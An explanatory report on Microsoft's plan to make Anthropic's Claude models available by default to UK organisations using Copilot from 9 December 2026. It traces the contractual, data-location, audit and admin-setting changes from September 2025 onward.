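# Claude switched on by default for UK users of Microsoft Copilot

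## What is due to change on 9 December 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Copilot is the AI assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations for use with their email, documents and meetings. On 9 December 2026 Microsoft plans to switch on Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, for UK organisations that use Copilot and have not chosen a setting for it. Until now the general setting for Claude has been off by default in the UK. An organisation's administrator can refuse before or after that date. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, for the technology site The Next Web, that an organisation that does nothing is treated as having agreed.

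Constantin lists five products that the change affects. Two are Copilot itself and Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps such as Word and Excel. The others are Researcher, which writes long reports from a user's files and the web; Copilot Studio, in which organisations build their own AI agents; and Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for making simple business software with little code.

### How Copilot answers a request

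Suppose a finance manager at a firm in Leeds asks Copilot to draft a reply to a supplier who disputes an invoice. Copilot first searches the firm's data for relevant material, such as the email thread, the contract or a spreadsheet of payments. It searches only what the manager has permission to open. Microsoft calls this step "grounding". Copilot then combines the useful passages with the manager's request in one prompt and sends it to a large language model, which writes the reply.

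The model holds none of the firm's files beforehand and works from what is in the prompt, so Microsoft can replace one company's model with another's and leave the rest of Copilot much as it was. But the change matters to anyone responsible for the firm's data, because whoever runs the model receives those passages from the emails and the contract.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supplied the models behind Copilot from the beginning. Microsoft added Claude in September 2025, first in Researcher and Copilot Studio (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also makes its own models, called MAI. By July 2026 these were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, still a small fraction of the total, according to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*. In September Microsoft was also testing Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, though not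 in the UK, as Endicott reported in *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*.

A single task can use models from two companies. Microsoft's example is Researcher, which can write a report with one model and then use another to make it more complete and better structured.

Microsoft says it uses models from more than one supplier because they differ in their strengths and in what they cost to run. The ranking of models also changes fast. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, told Fortune in March, as quoted in IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026). Endicott adds that a second supplier is a backup if the first has an outage. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026), an analyst's report for the firm Directions on Microsoft, gives the more commercial motive that Microsoft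 wants to depend less on OpenAI.

Microsoft is widening access to Claude in the UK while trying to rely on it less. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said in June that the company pays Anthropic a lot of money and aims to reduce and eventually eliminate that cost, The Decoder reported.

### What "default" means here

"Claude by default" can describe three quite different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

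"Enabled by default" can mean that Claude is available to people in the organisation without an administrator first turning it on. This is the change due on 9 December, and the phrase has this meaning from here on.

It can also mean that Claude is the preferred model, the one Copilot uses first when a user has not picked one. Microsoft changes its preferred model often. In May 2026 it made Claude the preferred model in Excel and PowerPoint. In July it named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks across several apps. IDM noted that Microsoft had not explained how the July decision fitted with the May one. Claude could have remained available to an organisation through both changes.

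OpenAI's models are due to stay in Copilot alongside Claude when Claude is switched on by default. Berry found in June that some Copilot features did not offer Claude.

Availability still matters in practice, because a request may go to Claude although the user never asked for it. Most people who use office software probably never open a menu of AI models, and Endicott describes a setting in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that lets Copilot pick the model for each task. How often it picks Claude depends on how Microsoft tunes the automatic choice. In guidance for administrators from the winter of 2025–26, Microsoft describes labels in Copilot that show when Claude is in use. People who build agents in Copilot Studio have to select the model themselves, and in Researcher users choose a button marked "Try Claude".

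Microsoft warns in the same guidance that some features work only when Anthropic's models are on, so an organisation that turns Claude off may lose those features as well as the choice of model.

### Who decides, and under which contract

The setting belongs to the tenant, which is one organisation's area of Microsoft's cloud, with its users, files and settings. A university's tenant, for example, holds its staff mailboxes, shared folders and access permissions. Two companies that use Copilot have separate tenants, so a decision in one does not affect the other.

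The administrator is the person who controls a tenant's settings. The settings for Claude are in the Microsoft 365 admin center, under the heading "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". Administrators will be able to turn Claude on for all users, no users, or specific users and groups, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), which describes the choices for tenants in the EU. An administrator at a law firm could therefore give Claude to a small test group and keep it from everyone who handles client files. The date is the deadline for stopping the automatic change, but administrators can still disable Claude at any time afterwards, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). The section on November 2026 covers what happens to each kind of tenant on the day.

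A subprocessor is a company that handles customers' data on behalf of Microsoft, under Microsoft's contract with the customer. A charity that uses Claude through Copilot has a contract with Microsoft, not Anthropic, and Microsoft has a separate contract with Anthropic. The Data Protection Addendum, which is part of Microsoft's contract with the customer, sets out how Microsoft and its subprocessors handle customers' data. Subprocessors may use the data only to provide the service Microsoft hired them for. Microsoft assesses a company's security and privacy before making it a subprocessor, and continues to check them afterwards.

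Microsoft has two other arrangements for outside models. In one, the AI company is what Microsoft calls an independent processor, which handles the data under its own terms and outside Microsoft's addendum. Anthropic began as one in Copilot. In the other, Microsoft hosts the company's model on Azure, its own cloud, and provides it to customers directly. It does this with OpenAI's models and says, "Data does not leave Microsoft." The contrast with the Claude arrangement is now slightly weaker, because Microsoft also plans to reach OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own connection for developers. It announced this when it adopted GPT-5.6 in July, IDM reported.

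### Storing data and processing it

Microsoft makes separate promises about where it stores customers' data and where the data is processed. Storing data means keeping it somewhere, such as on the disk that holds a mailbox. Processing means doing something with it, in this case running a model on a prompt. The two can happen in different countries. A Bristol firm may have all its files on UK servers and still have a passage from one of them sent abroad while a model writes an answer. UK customers should expect this with Claude, since Anthropic processes the data in the United States, according to Constantin.

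The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The UK is outside the boundary, so a company's tenant in Dublin is covered but its sister company's tenant in Belfast is not.

European customers have already seen the difference between the two kinds of promise. Their stored data was inside the boundary, but if they turned on Claude, its share of the processing happened outside. On 5 November, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, promised in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that organisations in the EU and EFTA could use Claude with processing inside the boundary by the end of 2026. In ten of these countries, organisations that want finer control over storage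 alone can keep their data at rest in their own country.

In-country processing is a separate commitment to run Copilot's AI processing inside one named country. In a footnote, Microsoft restricts it to prompts and answers from models hosted on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Claude is not one of those models, and Microsoft's guidance for administrators excludes Anthropic's models by name. A London insurer could therefore have its staff's questions answered in a UK data centre by an OpenAI model on Azure, but the commitment would not cover any questions that went to Claude.

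### Who is outside the change

Personal accounts are not affected, though the product names make this hard to see. For years Microsoft sold the workplace assistant as Microsoft 365 Copilot and used the name Microsoft Copilot for the consumer one. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the "Microsoft 365 Copilot app" would become the "Microsoft Copilot app" and would accept both work and personal accounts. Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* reported that users would see it as "Copilot". By November Lamanna was using "Microsoft Copilot" for the workplace product. Older Microsoft pages still say "Microsoft 365 Copilot", and a 2025 article about "Microsoft Copilot" may well be about the consumer assistant.

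A person can sign in to the same app with both a work and a personal account and switch between them. Microsoft explains in its notes on the update that data does not pass between the two accounts and that an organisation's controls apply only to the work account. The setting that changes on 9 December is one of those controls, so the change will not affect people using Copilot with a personal account.

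Where people with work accounts can come across Claude depends partly on their licence. Copilot Chat, the basic version, costs nothing extra for anyone with a Microsoft 365 licence at work, according to Microsoft. The fuller product needs a paid Copilot licence. From 15 April 2026, people with only the basic version no longer had Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote but kept it in Outlook, according to Imperial College London's notice to its users, *Copilot Chat Changes* (2026). They therefore cannot come across Claude in those four apps.

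It is less certain whether people with only the free version can use Claude in Copilot Chat. In a notice to administrators updated on 12 May, Microsoft (2026) offered it there to users with a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds access to multiple AI models*, a page from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists a choice of "GPT vs Claude" in a table row that covers free and paid Copilot Chat together. But the university's own description of its free version names only OpenAI's models, so the row probably merges two different cases. Microsoft's notice is the better evidence, and it suggests that the change excludes people with only the free version. An administrator who needs to be sure can check by testing an account without a paid licence.

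Copilot licensing is still changing. On 3 December, Hale (2026) reported for TechRadar, in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365*, that businesses can now buy Copilot on its own. An organisation without a Microsoft 365 subscription can therefore no longer assume that it has no paid Copilot users.

Anthropic's models are also unavailable in Microsoft's US government clouds and in its sovereign clouds, which Microsoft runs separately for customers with special legal needs. This exclusion does not apply to a UK council with an ordinary commercial tenant. Some of Anthropic's most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stay off everywhere until an administrator turns them on in a separate setting, because Anthropic keeps data from their use for a time.

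## September 2025 to January 2026: from opt-in extra to Microsoft subprocessor, with the UK left off

Microsoft first added Claude to Copilot on 24 September 2025, in Researcher and Copilot Studio. Researcher had previously offered only OpenAI's reasoning models, and users could now pick Claude Opus 4.1 instead. In Copilot Studio, people building agents could pick Opus 4.1 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and a single agent could use Claude for some tasks and an OpenAI model for others. Copilot Chat and Copilot in the Office apps still used OpenAI's models.

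Microsoft told administrators the same day through the Message Center, its notice board for coming changes. PUPUWEB's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Researcher And Microsoft Copilot Studio Expanding Model Choice* (2025) reproduces the full notice, MC1158765. Claude was off until an administrator opted in. To use it in Researcher, an organisation also needed paid Copilot licences and a place in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme for experimental features. Microsoft offered the Copilot Studio version as a preview for experimentation, not for live uses such as customer service.

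Opting in also meant accepting Anthropic's terms on the organisation's behalf. An IT manager at a housing association could therefore commit the association to terms from a company its lawyers had never dealt with. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, lists the same conditions.

### What the September terms left out

Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot*, told customers to read the fine print. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and customers who chose it gave up many of the protections they had with OpenAI's models. Microsoft listed in its documentation what did not apply:

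- The Product Terms, which contain Microsoft's general obligations, and the Data Protection Addendum.
- Microsoft's commitments on data residency, meaning where it keeps customers' data. The Message Center notice added that the EU Data Boundary did not apply either.
- Microsoft's audit and compliance requirements.
- The service level agreements, in which Microsoft promises a certain amount of uptime.
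- The Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers if someone sues them for copyright infringement over what Copilot writes.

Anthropic's commercial terms and its own data processing addendum applied instead.

In the April edition of its addendum, Microsoft (2025) limited its commitments to data in environments that it or its subprocessors control, and excluded outside environments that the customer selects. Anthropic was not a subprocessor in September, so Microsoft described the use of Claude as the customer's own decision to share data with Anthropic. Once a passage from an email reached Anthropic's servers, Microsoft's contract no longer covered it.

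Microsoft still ran the searches and chose the passages, as it does for any Copilot request. For a set of Claude-based agents that create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Microsoft says the searches also respect sensitivity labels, and it saves the finished documents in the organisation's own storage. But Microsoft took no contractual responsibility for what happened to the passages once Anthropic had them.

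### What the specialists objected to

Microsoft 365 administrators were unimpressed. The bluntest early criticism came in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, a post by the team behind a long-running handbook for administrators. Microsoft had spent more than two years building security and compliance controls around Copilot, but those controls didn't cover the use of Claude, and the post concluded that "all bets are off" for organisations that chose it. It predicted that few organisations would use Claude and that Microsoft had a huge amount of work to do before outside models became a serious option.

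Its main concern was the loss of audit records. Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, logs Copilot use so that a compliance officer can later check who used it, when, and which files it drew on. A hospital trust that suspected someone of using Copilot to go through patient letters would turn to these records.

In November the same blog tested what Purview recorded, in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Auditing Claude Usage with the Copilot Researcher Agent* (2025). The tester first put several questions to Researcher using OpenAI's model as a baseline, then looked for differences when Researcher used Claude. The records included the agent's name, Researcher, but not the model's. Runs with Claude seemed to produce more messages, so the tester wrote a script that marked some records with more than three messages as "likely use of Claude LLM".

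The tester acknowledged that this was a guess based on one tenant. Even so, the gap in the records meant an organisation could tell that an employee had used Researcher but not whether any of its data had gone to Anthropic.

The test also showed that the September post had been somewhat too pessimistic. Purview did create records when people used Claude, and at least one listed the sources Researcher had consulted. Organisations had still lost some useful detail from the audit trail.

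### The Azure agreement of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. In return, according to Microsoft, Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion.

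Microsoft also committed to keeping Claude available across its Copilot products, including Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Businesses that build their own software on Azure would get Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service that offers models from many companies. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) presented the deal as a sign that AI developers and cloud companies now depend closely on each other even as they compete.

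Copilot's Claude requests did not move to Azure as a result, at least not at first. In January, Berry (2026) found in *Data Risks* that customers' data still went to Anthropic for processing, mostly in Amazon's and Google's data centres and mainly in the United States.

The agreement helps explain what Microsoft did next. Microsoft had promised to keep Claude in Copilot and was about to invest in Anthropic, so it had good reason to remove the contractual obstacles that were putting customers off. But neither company publicly linked the next step to the deal, and the criticism since September was reason enough.

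### December 2025: Anthropic becomes a subprocessor

On 8 December Microsoft published a second Message Center notice, MC1193290 (copied in itelio's *Coming Soon*). Microsoft said it had taken on Anthropic as a subprocessor and would offer Claude in Copilot under its own contract from 7 January 2026. It would also switch Claude on by default for most commercial customers. Administrators could opt out straight away.

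Microsoft's addendum covers data in the environments of its subprocessors. This clause excluded Claude in September, when Anthropic was not a subprocessor, but covered Anthropic's work for Copilot once it became one. Customer data could still go to the same American data centre in January as it had in December, but Microsoft was now responsible to the customer for how Anthropic handled it.

| | From 24 September 2025 | From 7 January 2026 |
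|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position | Separate company, under its own terms | Microsoft's subprocessor |
| Terms that apply | Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing addendum | Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum |
| Copyright cover from Microsoft | No | Yes, in Copilot and Copilot Studio |
| Audit | Outside Microsoft's audit controls | No specific promise in the notice |
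| Service levels | Microsoft's agreements did not apply | No specific promise in the notice |
| EU Data Boundary | Outside | Outside |
| In-country processing | Outside | Outside |
| Setting for UK tenants | Off | Off |

Claude also came under "enterprise data protection", Microsoft's name for the privacy and security commitments that come with Copilot at work. Berry adds that Anthropic does not train its models on customers' data under the new arrangement.

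So Microsoft had answered the complaints about the contract and copyright, but not the one about location. It did not say in the notice whether Purview's audit records would start to include the model's name, which the November test had found missing.

This was enough for at least one critic. The Office 365 for IT Pros blog had said in September that all bets were off, and its later post, *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, called the original launch rushed and badly handled. But the author had liked Claude's work in Researcher and now planned to turn it on in their own tenant, which was in one of the regions where Claude would stay off by default. The author thought Microsoft could have avoided much of the fuss by offering the same protection for every model from the start.

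McCann (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, wrote for the trade site UC Today that the new status meant organisations would not need to negotiate separate terms with Anthropic or carry out additional assessments of it. The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful because, under the addendum, Microsoft leaves customers to decide whether a product is suitable for information that particular laws protect. Berry more cautiously advised organisations to check that subprocessor status meets their own rules, and to disable Claude until any questions are answered. A later section covers what UK law expects of organisations in this position.

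The change took effect 30 days after Microsoft published MC1193290. At the time, Microsoft's addendum promised at least six months' notice of most new subprocessors, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Microsoft may have announced Anthropic earlier elsewhere, such as in its public list of subprocessors, so the short gap does not prove that it broke the promise. The length of notice mattered less in the UK, where Claude would stay off until an administrator turned it on.

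### Why the UK stayed off

Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off by default for those in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Administrators could change either setting. Government and sovereign clouds had no setting because Claude was not available there. Microsoft said the US government clouds lacked Claude because it was not yet certified under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services.

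In its guidance, Microsoft noted that Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary and, where they applied, Microsoft's in-country processing commitments. Immediately afterwards, it said that Claude would be off by default for customers inside the boundary and in the UK. Office 365 for IT Pros concluded that the cause was probably Anthropic's processing in the United States.

This explains the default in the EU and EFTA well. Microsoft had promised to process those customers' data inside the boundary, and switching on a model that worked outside it without their agreement would have undercut that promise.

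The explanation is weaker for the UK, which is not in the boundary. The remaining possible explanation is in-country processing, which Microsoft had only just begun to offer. Topedia's *Reminder* (2026), a post by a systems engineer, lists Australia, India, Japan and the UK as the first four countries to get it by the end of 2025. Claude was outside that commitment in all four. Yet the regional exceptions covered only the EU, EFTA and the UK, so Claude was on by default for ordinary commercial tenants in Sydney or Tokyo but off for those in London.

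Microsoft must have had another reason for grouping the UK with its neighbours. The most likely reason is that UK data protection law is still close to the EU's, so Microsoft could expect British customers to raise the same objections as German or Irish ones. Microsoft did not give that reason in its guidance. The UK's place in the group was Microsoft's decision, and no promise comparable to the EU Data Boundary prevented Microsoft from changing it later.

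### Opting in again

Microsoft did not carry earlier opt-ins over to the new arrangement. Suppose an architecture practice in Manchester had turned Claude on in October 2025. Its administrator had agreed to Anthropic's terms, which were being phased out. Under the December notice, the practice had to opt in again through a new setting that was off by default. An American firm would have Claude on by default, even if it had never opted in.

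Office 365 for IT Pros observed that this had some logic. The first consent was to a different contract, so it was reasonable to ask customers in these regions whether they accepted the new one.

For a time, the old and new settings appeared near each other in the admin center under similar names, which a reader of the blog reported as "AI providers for other large language models" and "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". In its instructions, Microsoft directed administrators to the "Data access" page to turn Claude on and the "User access" page to turn it off. Organisations that wanted Claude in Copilot Studio also had to deal with further controls in a separate admin center for Power Platform.

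It is also unclear exactly when the old opt-ins stopped working. Microsoft's notice reads as though they ended on 7 January, when the company deprecated the old setting. But software companies often deprecate a feature well before removing it, and on a later page Microsoft dates the setting's final shutdown to 1 May 2026. Some early adopters in the UK may therefore have kept using Claude under Anthropic's terms for several months after the new ones came in. An organisation that needs to know which contract covered its data in early 2026 should check when its administrator changed the setting rather than rely on the January date.

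### A slow start

Administrators who did opt in often had to wait. Microsoft had planned the change for 7 January but repeatedly delayed it for Researcher, according to the edits to its notice preserved in cloudscout.one's *Coming Soon* (2025). On 13 January Microsoft said Claude was arriving in Researcher in phases and should be broadly available by the end of the month. On 2 February it said the work was taking longer than expected because of "additional validation", without explaining what it was validating. On 3 March it moved the expected finish to the end of March.

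During those weeks, a UK organisation could have the right setting and licences and still find no Claude option in Researcher. The tool otherwise worked as before, with OpenAI's models.

Organisations that left Claude off gave up little at this stage. Berry judged in January that Copilot's existing functions would work as normal, since Claude was optional and the default OpenAI model was unaffected. The exception was the agents that create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which ran on Claude. Microsoft had no equivalent that used another company's model.

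## February to October 2026: Claude enters the Office apps, and some models begin to keep data

UK organisations that left Claude off missed out on more from March 2026, when Microsoft rebuilt a feature of SharePoint around it. SharePoint, where organisations that use Microsoft 365 keep shared files and internal web pages, already had an AI assistant called Knowledge Agent in public preview. On 2 March Microsoft told administrators that it would rename the assistant AI in SharePoint and run it on an Anthropic model that could plan and carry out jobs across sites, lists and document libraries. Pupuweb's *AI in SharePoint (Knowledge Agent)* (2026) has the full notice.

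UK organisations in the preview lost the assistant unless an administrator turned Claude on. Their staff could still see its floating button, but anyone who typed a request got an error message about the organisation's "AI provider settings" and a suggestion to contact the IT department. Microsoft advised organisations to leave the preview if they did not want Claude, so that staff would not see the error.

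An administrator could not turn Claude on for SharePoint alone. Microsoft said in the notice that the same setting made Claude available to Copilot features across Microsoft 365. A museum that wanted help tidying its document libraries therefore had to make Claude available for its emails and contracts as well. Until late April it also had to do this for the whole organisation, because Microsoft did not yet let administrators choose specific users or groups.

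This affected few people, since the assistant was a preview for users with paid Copilot licences, and Microsoft said other models would follow. But Microsoft had now built an assistant that ran only on Claude, knowing that the setting was off in the UK. It attributed that setting to "EU data boundary commitments", although the UK is outside the boundary.

Claude reached Copilot Chat the same month. Users with a paid licence could pick it from a menu beside OpenAI's models, at no extra cost according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft planned to start the rollout on 10 March and finish by the end of the month, but it ran into April. According to Pupuweb's (2026) summary of the original notice, UK users would have no access. By May, Microsoft was instead describing Claude as off by default in the UK, with administrators able to opt in.

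Also in March, Microsoft was testing Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, with a few customers. Datta reported in *Microsoft adds AI agents powered by Anthropic to Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Cowork ran on Claude. Microsoft made it generally available on 16 June. By then, a UK organisation without Claude was missing much more than a choice of model, because it probably could not use Cowork at first.

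### The apps-only setting

In April Microsoft added a second setting for Claude, available only in the EU, EFTA and the UK. It controlled Claude only in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer, while the general setting controlled Claude throughout Copilot. Microsoft's name for this apps-only setting was "Copilot in M365 apps with Anthropic models".

The general setting was off by default in these regions, but Microsoft turned the apps-only setting on. If an administrator did nothing, Claude would become available in Excel and PowerPoint on 4 May, according to the notice, MC1269241, copied in Tophhie Cloud Blog's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026). Microsoft created the notice on 3 April, according to cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026), so administrators had a month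 to react. Both dates were bank holidays in the UK, the first being Good Friday.

Microsoft's contract would apply, as elsewhere in Copilot. Microsoft said that the processing would happen outside the EU Data Boundary, but that it would encrypt the data in transit and store no customer data outside the boundary.

It is harder to establish which UK tenants had the setting on. Microsoft's page for administrators gives a default only for tenants created after 25 March 2026, for which the setting is on. Administrators of older tenants have to look in the Message Center for a notice about their own. The Spanish IT company Everywan found this odd in *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, since two otherwise identical firms could have different settings because one had signed up a few weeks later. It also pointed out that the rule leaves out most organisations,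 because few tenants are that new.

In its April notice, MC1269241, Microsoft listed UK tenants among those affected and wrote that "this setting is enabled by default for your tenant" unless the general setting was already on. Microsoft can limit a notice to the tenants it concerns, as it did with the SharePoint notice, so an older UK tenant that received MC1269241 had the apps-only setting on. Microsoft has not published how many older UK tenants received it.

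Microsoft says that the setting, where it was on, let Copilot use Anthropic's models by default when creating or refining content in these apps. In May Microsoft also made Claude the preferred model in Excel and PowerPoint. An accountant in Cardiff who asked Copilot to rework a spreadsheet that month could have been using Claude without having chosen it, even if their organisation's general setting for Claude was off.

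### Was Claude already on in the UK?

Microsoft contradicts itself on this. On the same page about the apps-only setting, it warns that if an organisation has not enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor, "access to Anthropic models and related features is no longer available". The general setting enables Anthropic as a subprocessor so, taken literally, the warning means that a UK tenant with that setting off could not use Claude anywhere, whatever its apps-only setting.

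Some specialists read it that way. The licensing advisers at schneider.im called the general setting a prerequisite and concluded that Copilot does not use Claude at all without it. Everywan thought that the general setting appeared to control the other one, but would not claim to know the status of any particular tenant.

The trouble with this reading is that it leaves the apps-only setting with nothing to do. Microsoft also explains that once the general setting is on, even for one small group, the apps-only setting locks and nobody can change it. An administrator can therefore use the apps-only setting only while the general setting is off. If Claude were unavailable then as well, turning the apps-only setting on or off would never make any difference:

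| General setting | Apps-only setting | If the apps-only setting works by itself | If it also needs the general setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No Claude | No Claude |
| Off | On | Claude in Excel and PowerPoint | No Claude |
| On for some or all users | Locked | The general setting decides | The general setting decides |

Microsoft is unlikely to have built a setting with no effect and then given customers a month's warning of it. The stricter reading also makes little sense of the April notice, in which Microsoft said that nothing would change for tenants whose general setting was on, and that otherwise Claude would arrive in the apps on 4 May.

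The contrary warning comes straight after the news that on 1 May Microsoft had shut down the old setting through which early adopters had accepted Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft was probably telling those customers that their old opt-in no longer worked, and worded the warning too broadly.

Claude was probably available in Excel and PowerPoint from May in UK tenants with the apps-only setting on, seven months before Microsoft's planned date for enabling it generally. This is an inference from how the settings fit together, and a test on a UK tenant would be better evidence. Microsoft also made the rollout depend on Anthropic's available computing capacity, so some tenants with the setting on may still have had to wait for Claude.

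Word followed a different rule for at least part of the year. On 30 April, Microsoft said in *Anthropic models available when editing Word documents* (2026) that users could soon pick Claude when editing in Word, but that it would stay off in the EU, EFTA and the UK until an administrator enabled it. This did not conflict with the apps-only setting, which did not yet cover Word. A UK firm could easily have had Claude on in Excel and off in Word during the same week in late May.

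Understandably, people went on describing Claude as off in the UK. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a guide for UK and EU customers, did so on 22 April, nearly three weeks after Microsoft's notice. The guide also gave better advice: to check each app separately rather than assume that Claude was simply on or off. An IT manager who checked only the general setting in May could have wrongly assured the board, in good faith, that nobody was using Claude.

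For these organisations, the December change will only extend Claude from a few Office apps to the rest of Copilot. Microsoft plans to retire the apps-only setting the same day.

### Flex routing and the OpenAI setting

Microsoft changed two other defaults in the same months. Neither concerned Claude, but they make the April decision look less like an exception.

One was flex routing, which Microsoft introduced for tenants in the EU and EFTA on 17 April (the notice is in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*). It lets Microsoft run Copilot's models outside the EU Data Boundary at times of peak demand, so that users do not have to wait. Stored data stays inside the boundary, except for a limited amount of pseudonymised data (data with the direct identifiers replaced) that Microsoft may keep elsewhere for security and operations. *OpenAI becomes a subprocessor in Microsoft 365*,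 by the Dutch IT company Wortell, lists the United States, Canada and Australia as possible processing locations. Flex routing was on by default. Administrators could turn it off, but Microsoft could take up to a week to apply the change.

The UK was not on the list. Flex routing is an exception to the EU Data Boundary, which had never covered UK tenants. Like the apps-only setting, flex routing is on by default for tenants created after 25 March, according to Wortell, and administrators of older tenants have to consult the Message Center. Microsoft seems to have decided around then to start new European customers with looser settings on where their data is processed.

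Microsoft also made OpenAI a subprocessor, like Anthropic, so that OpenAI could run some of Copilot's OpenAI models on its own infrastructure. Until the summer, Microsoft had run all of them on Azure. It added OpenAI to its public list of subprocessors on 23 June, according to *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026), written for the change-tracking service ChangePilot.

Microsoft told administrators about the new setting on 9 July, in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026). The setting would be off at first, but 15 days later, on 24 July, Microsoft would turn it on for "eligible customers" unless an administrator had selected "No users". Microsoft later chose a similar procedure for Claude in the UK.

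Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum covers the models that OpenAI runs. Unlike Claude at the time, they are also inside the EU Data Boundary, with some exceptions. Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* explains that, like Claude, they are outside the in-country processing commitment. A UK organisation that had chosen Copilot because Microsoft would process its prompts in the UK therefore had the same reason to check this setting as the one for Claude. Jain adds that these models lack some assurance documents, including an attestation under PCI DSS, the payment card security standard.

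It is not entirely clear whether the automatic change covered the UK. Microsoft described the rollout as worldwide without naming or excluding the UK, and did not say who was eligible. In a second notice, MC1421915, Microsoft presented the setting as opt-in. Jain believes this version went to special groups, such as customers with strict compliance needs, though this is Jain's explanation, not Microsoft's.

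Even so, ordinary UK tenants were probably included. Wortell told its Dutch readers to expect the change on 24 July, which suggests that Microsoft had not exempted Europe as it had with Claude in January. Berry (2026), an independent analyst, wrote in August in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that the models had come on for eligible commercial customers, and mentioned no exception for the UK. A UK administrator can find out by checking which of the two notices the organisation received and what the setting now shows.

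Turning the setting off leaves the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure in Copilot. Users may not be able to tell whether they have one of these or a model that the setting controls. Berry could not see how Microsoft would distinguish the two in Copilot's model menu.

### GPT-5.6 takes first place

GPT-5.6 became Copilot's preferred model on 9 July, the same day Microsoft announced the OpenAI setting. Claude had been the preferred model in Excel and PowerPoint for about two months. According to Quartz (2026), GPT-5.6 is a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, and Microsoft said it had worked with OpenAI to tune them for office work. OpenAI promised deeper analysis in Excel with fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Since AI companies usually charge by the token, that would make the model cheaper to run.

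The change reached even Cowork, which Microsoft had worked closely with Anthropic to build. At launch, Cowork used Claude and the same software for managing tasks as Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork. IDM reported that an OpenAI model now had first place in Microsoft's Cowork.

In a UK tenant with the apps-only setting on, Copilot probably sent fewer spreadsheets and slides to Claude after July than before, though Microsoft has published no figures that would show this. Claude remained available, and Microsoft kept adding new versions. Microsoft's list of Copilot updates gives 2 July for Claude Sonnet 5, a week before GPT-5.6 took over, and 24 July for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 4 September, and on 22 September Microsoft announced one new model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

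By October, an organisation that had reviewed "Claude in Copilot" only once, in May, would have been using different models from the ones it assessed, and to a different extent, even if its administrator had changed no settings.

### Fable 5 and the return of Anthropic's own terms

Sonnet and Opus work in Copilot under Microsoft's contract. Anthropic's most capable models do not, because Anthropic insists on keeping data from their use.

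In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more powerful class of models. It gave access only to selected partners, who could use the model's cybersecurity skills to strengthen their own systems. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to make it safe for general use. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic also introduced a new policy of keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered Fable 5.

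Many business customers were used to zero data retention, in which the AI company checks each prompt and answer and then discards them. Anthropic objected that the most sophisticated misuse can't be seen in any single request. Someone preparing a cyberattack can ask for one harmless-looking piece of code at a time, over several days and from several accounts. A thief using a company's stolen password also sends requests that look ordinary individually. Anthropic has to compare requests over time to notice the pattern.

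That is a good argument for keeping data for some time, but it does not show that the period should be 30 days. Anthropic did not try to show that, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) observed. Anthropic did promise not to train models on the data and to log each time a person looked at it.

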